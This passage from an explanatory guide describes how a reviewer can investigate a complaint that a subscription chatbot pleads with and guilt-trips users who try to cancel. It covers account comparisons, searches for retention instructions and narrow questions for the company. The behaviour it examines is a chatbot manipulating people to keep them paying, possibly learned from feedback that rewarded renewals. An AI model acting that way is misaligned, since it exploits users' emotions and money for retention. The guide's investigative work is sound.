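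To test whether the pleading depends on the subscription, the reviewer can mention the sleep problem on a new, unpaid account and then say goodbye. If the chatbot pleads only with paying customers, the cause is more likely to be a retention instruction or some other part of the app that responds to payment. If it pleads with everyone, the subscription probably isn't the reason. A difference between the accounts could instead come from months of memories in the older one, or from the company testing different versions of the app on different customers. To rule out memory, the reviewer would also need a paying account with no history.

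### Looking for instructions and asking the company

Some companies publish their chatbots' system prompts, and others describe advertising arrangements, model switching or experiments in help pages and announcements. The reviewer should look for versions from the date of the conversation, since the company may have changed the chatbot's instructions afterwards. Complaints from other users can also suggest what to look for, as they did with ChatGPT's safety router.

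A published instruction to retain customers would be the best evidence of that history that an outsider is likely to find, but it wouldn't prove that the instruction caused this reply. Not finding one is weak evidence that none exists, because most system prompts are private. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to make sure people know they are talking to an AI system, but it doesn't require them to disclose what the system is meant to get people to do.

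The last step is to ask the company, and the questions should be narrow. "Does your chatbot manipulate people?" invites a statement about the company's values. More useful questions would be:

- Did a person or a model write this reply?
- Which model and system prompt were active at that time?
- Did the instructions mention cancellation or retention?
- Did training, or the choice among candidate replies, reward longer conversations or renewals?
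- Has the company measured how such replies affect cancellations, and what did it do with the result?

The company's answer about instructions is evidence about the first history, and its answer about rewards is evidence about feedback training. If the company can rule out both, imitation and reasoning about guilt remain, and it would need to run its own tests to tell them apart. The company may not know the cause itself. It could truthfully say "We never designed it to do this" about a chatbot that learned to plead from ratings.

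An outsider usually can't verify the company's reply. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr make the same point about notices that disclose a chatbot's purpose, which depend on what the company reports and can mislead. They say the duty to provide these notices should be binding and open to audit. The reply is still worth having because a specific statement about a system prompt can later turn out to be false, which makes it riskier to invent than a general denial. The company also learns about the pleading from the request, which makes it harder to call later pleas an accident.

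### Judging the complaint without guessing the motive

Whether the chatbot pushed the subscriber is a separate question from whether it meant to, so the claim that a chatbot has no mind is not enough to reject the complaint. Shi and colleagues study manipulative replies without attributing intent to the model. They look at the effect on users because it is often unclear whether anyone designed a reply or it emerged from training. The subscriber may also have noticed something real about the app and explained it badly, as people often do with a faulty machine.

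The opposite error is to treat a strong, sincere feeling as proof of a plan. The subscriber saw only the chatbot's words, and their certainty may come from something they heard about the company, since people rated the same chatbot as more manipulative after learning about a hidden aim. What the subscriber heard may well be correct, but the reviewer should then check it directly instead of counting the feeling as separate confirmation.

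Suppose the chatbot made a guilt appeal in 12 of 20 repeated conversations, but in only 3 of 20 when the subscription had already renewed. Suppose also that the company declined to answer. The reviewer could uphold the complaint that the app pressures people who cancel, and add that the pressure appears to depend on whether a payment is at risk. The difference would make a retention instruction, or reasoning about guilt, more likely, but it wouldn't justify accusing the company or the model of a plan. The reviewer could still ask the company to remove the guilt appeals, then repeat the 20 conversations to check whether it had.
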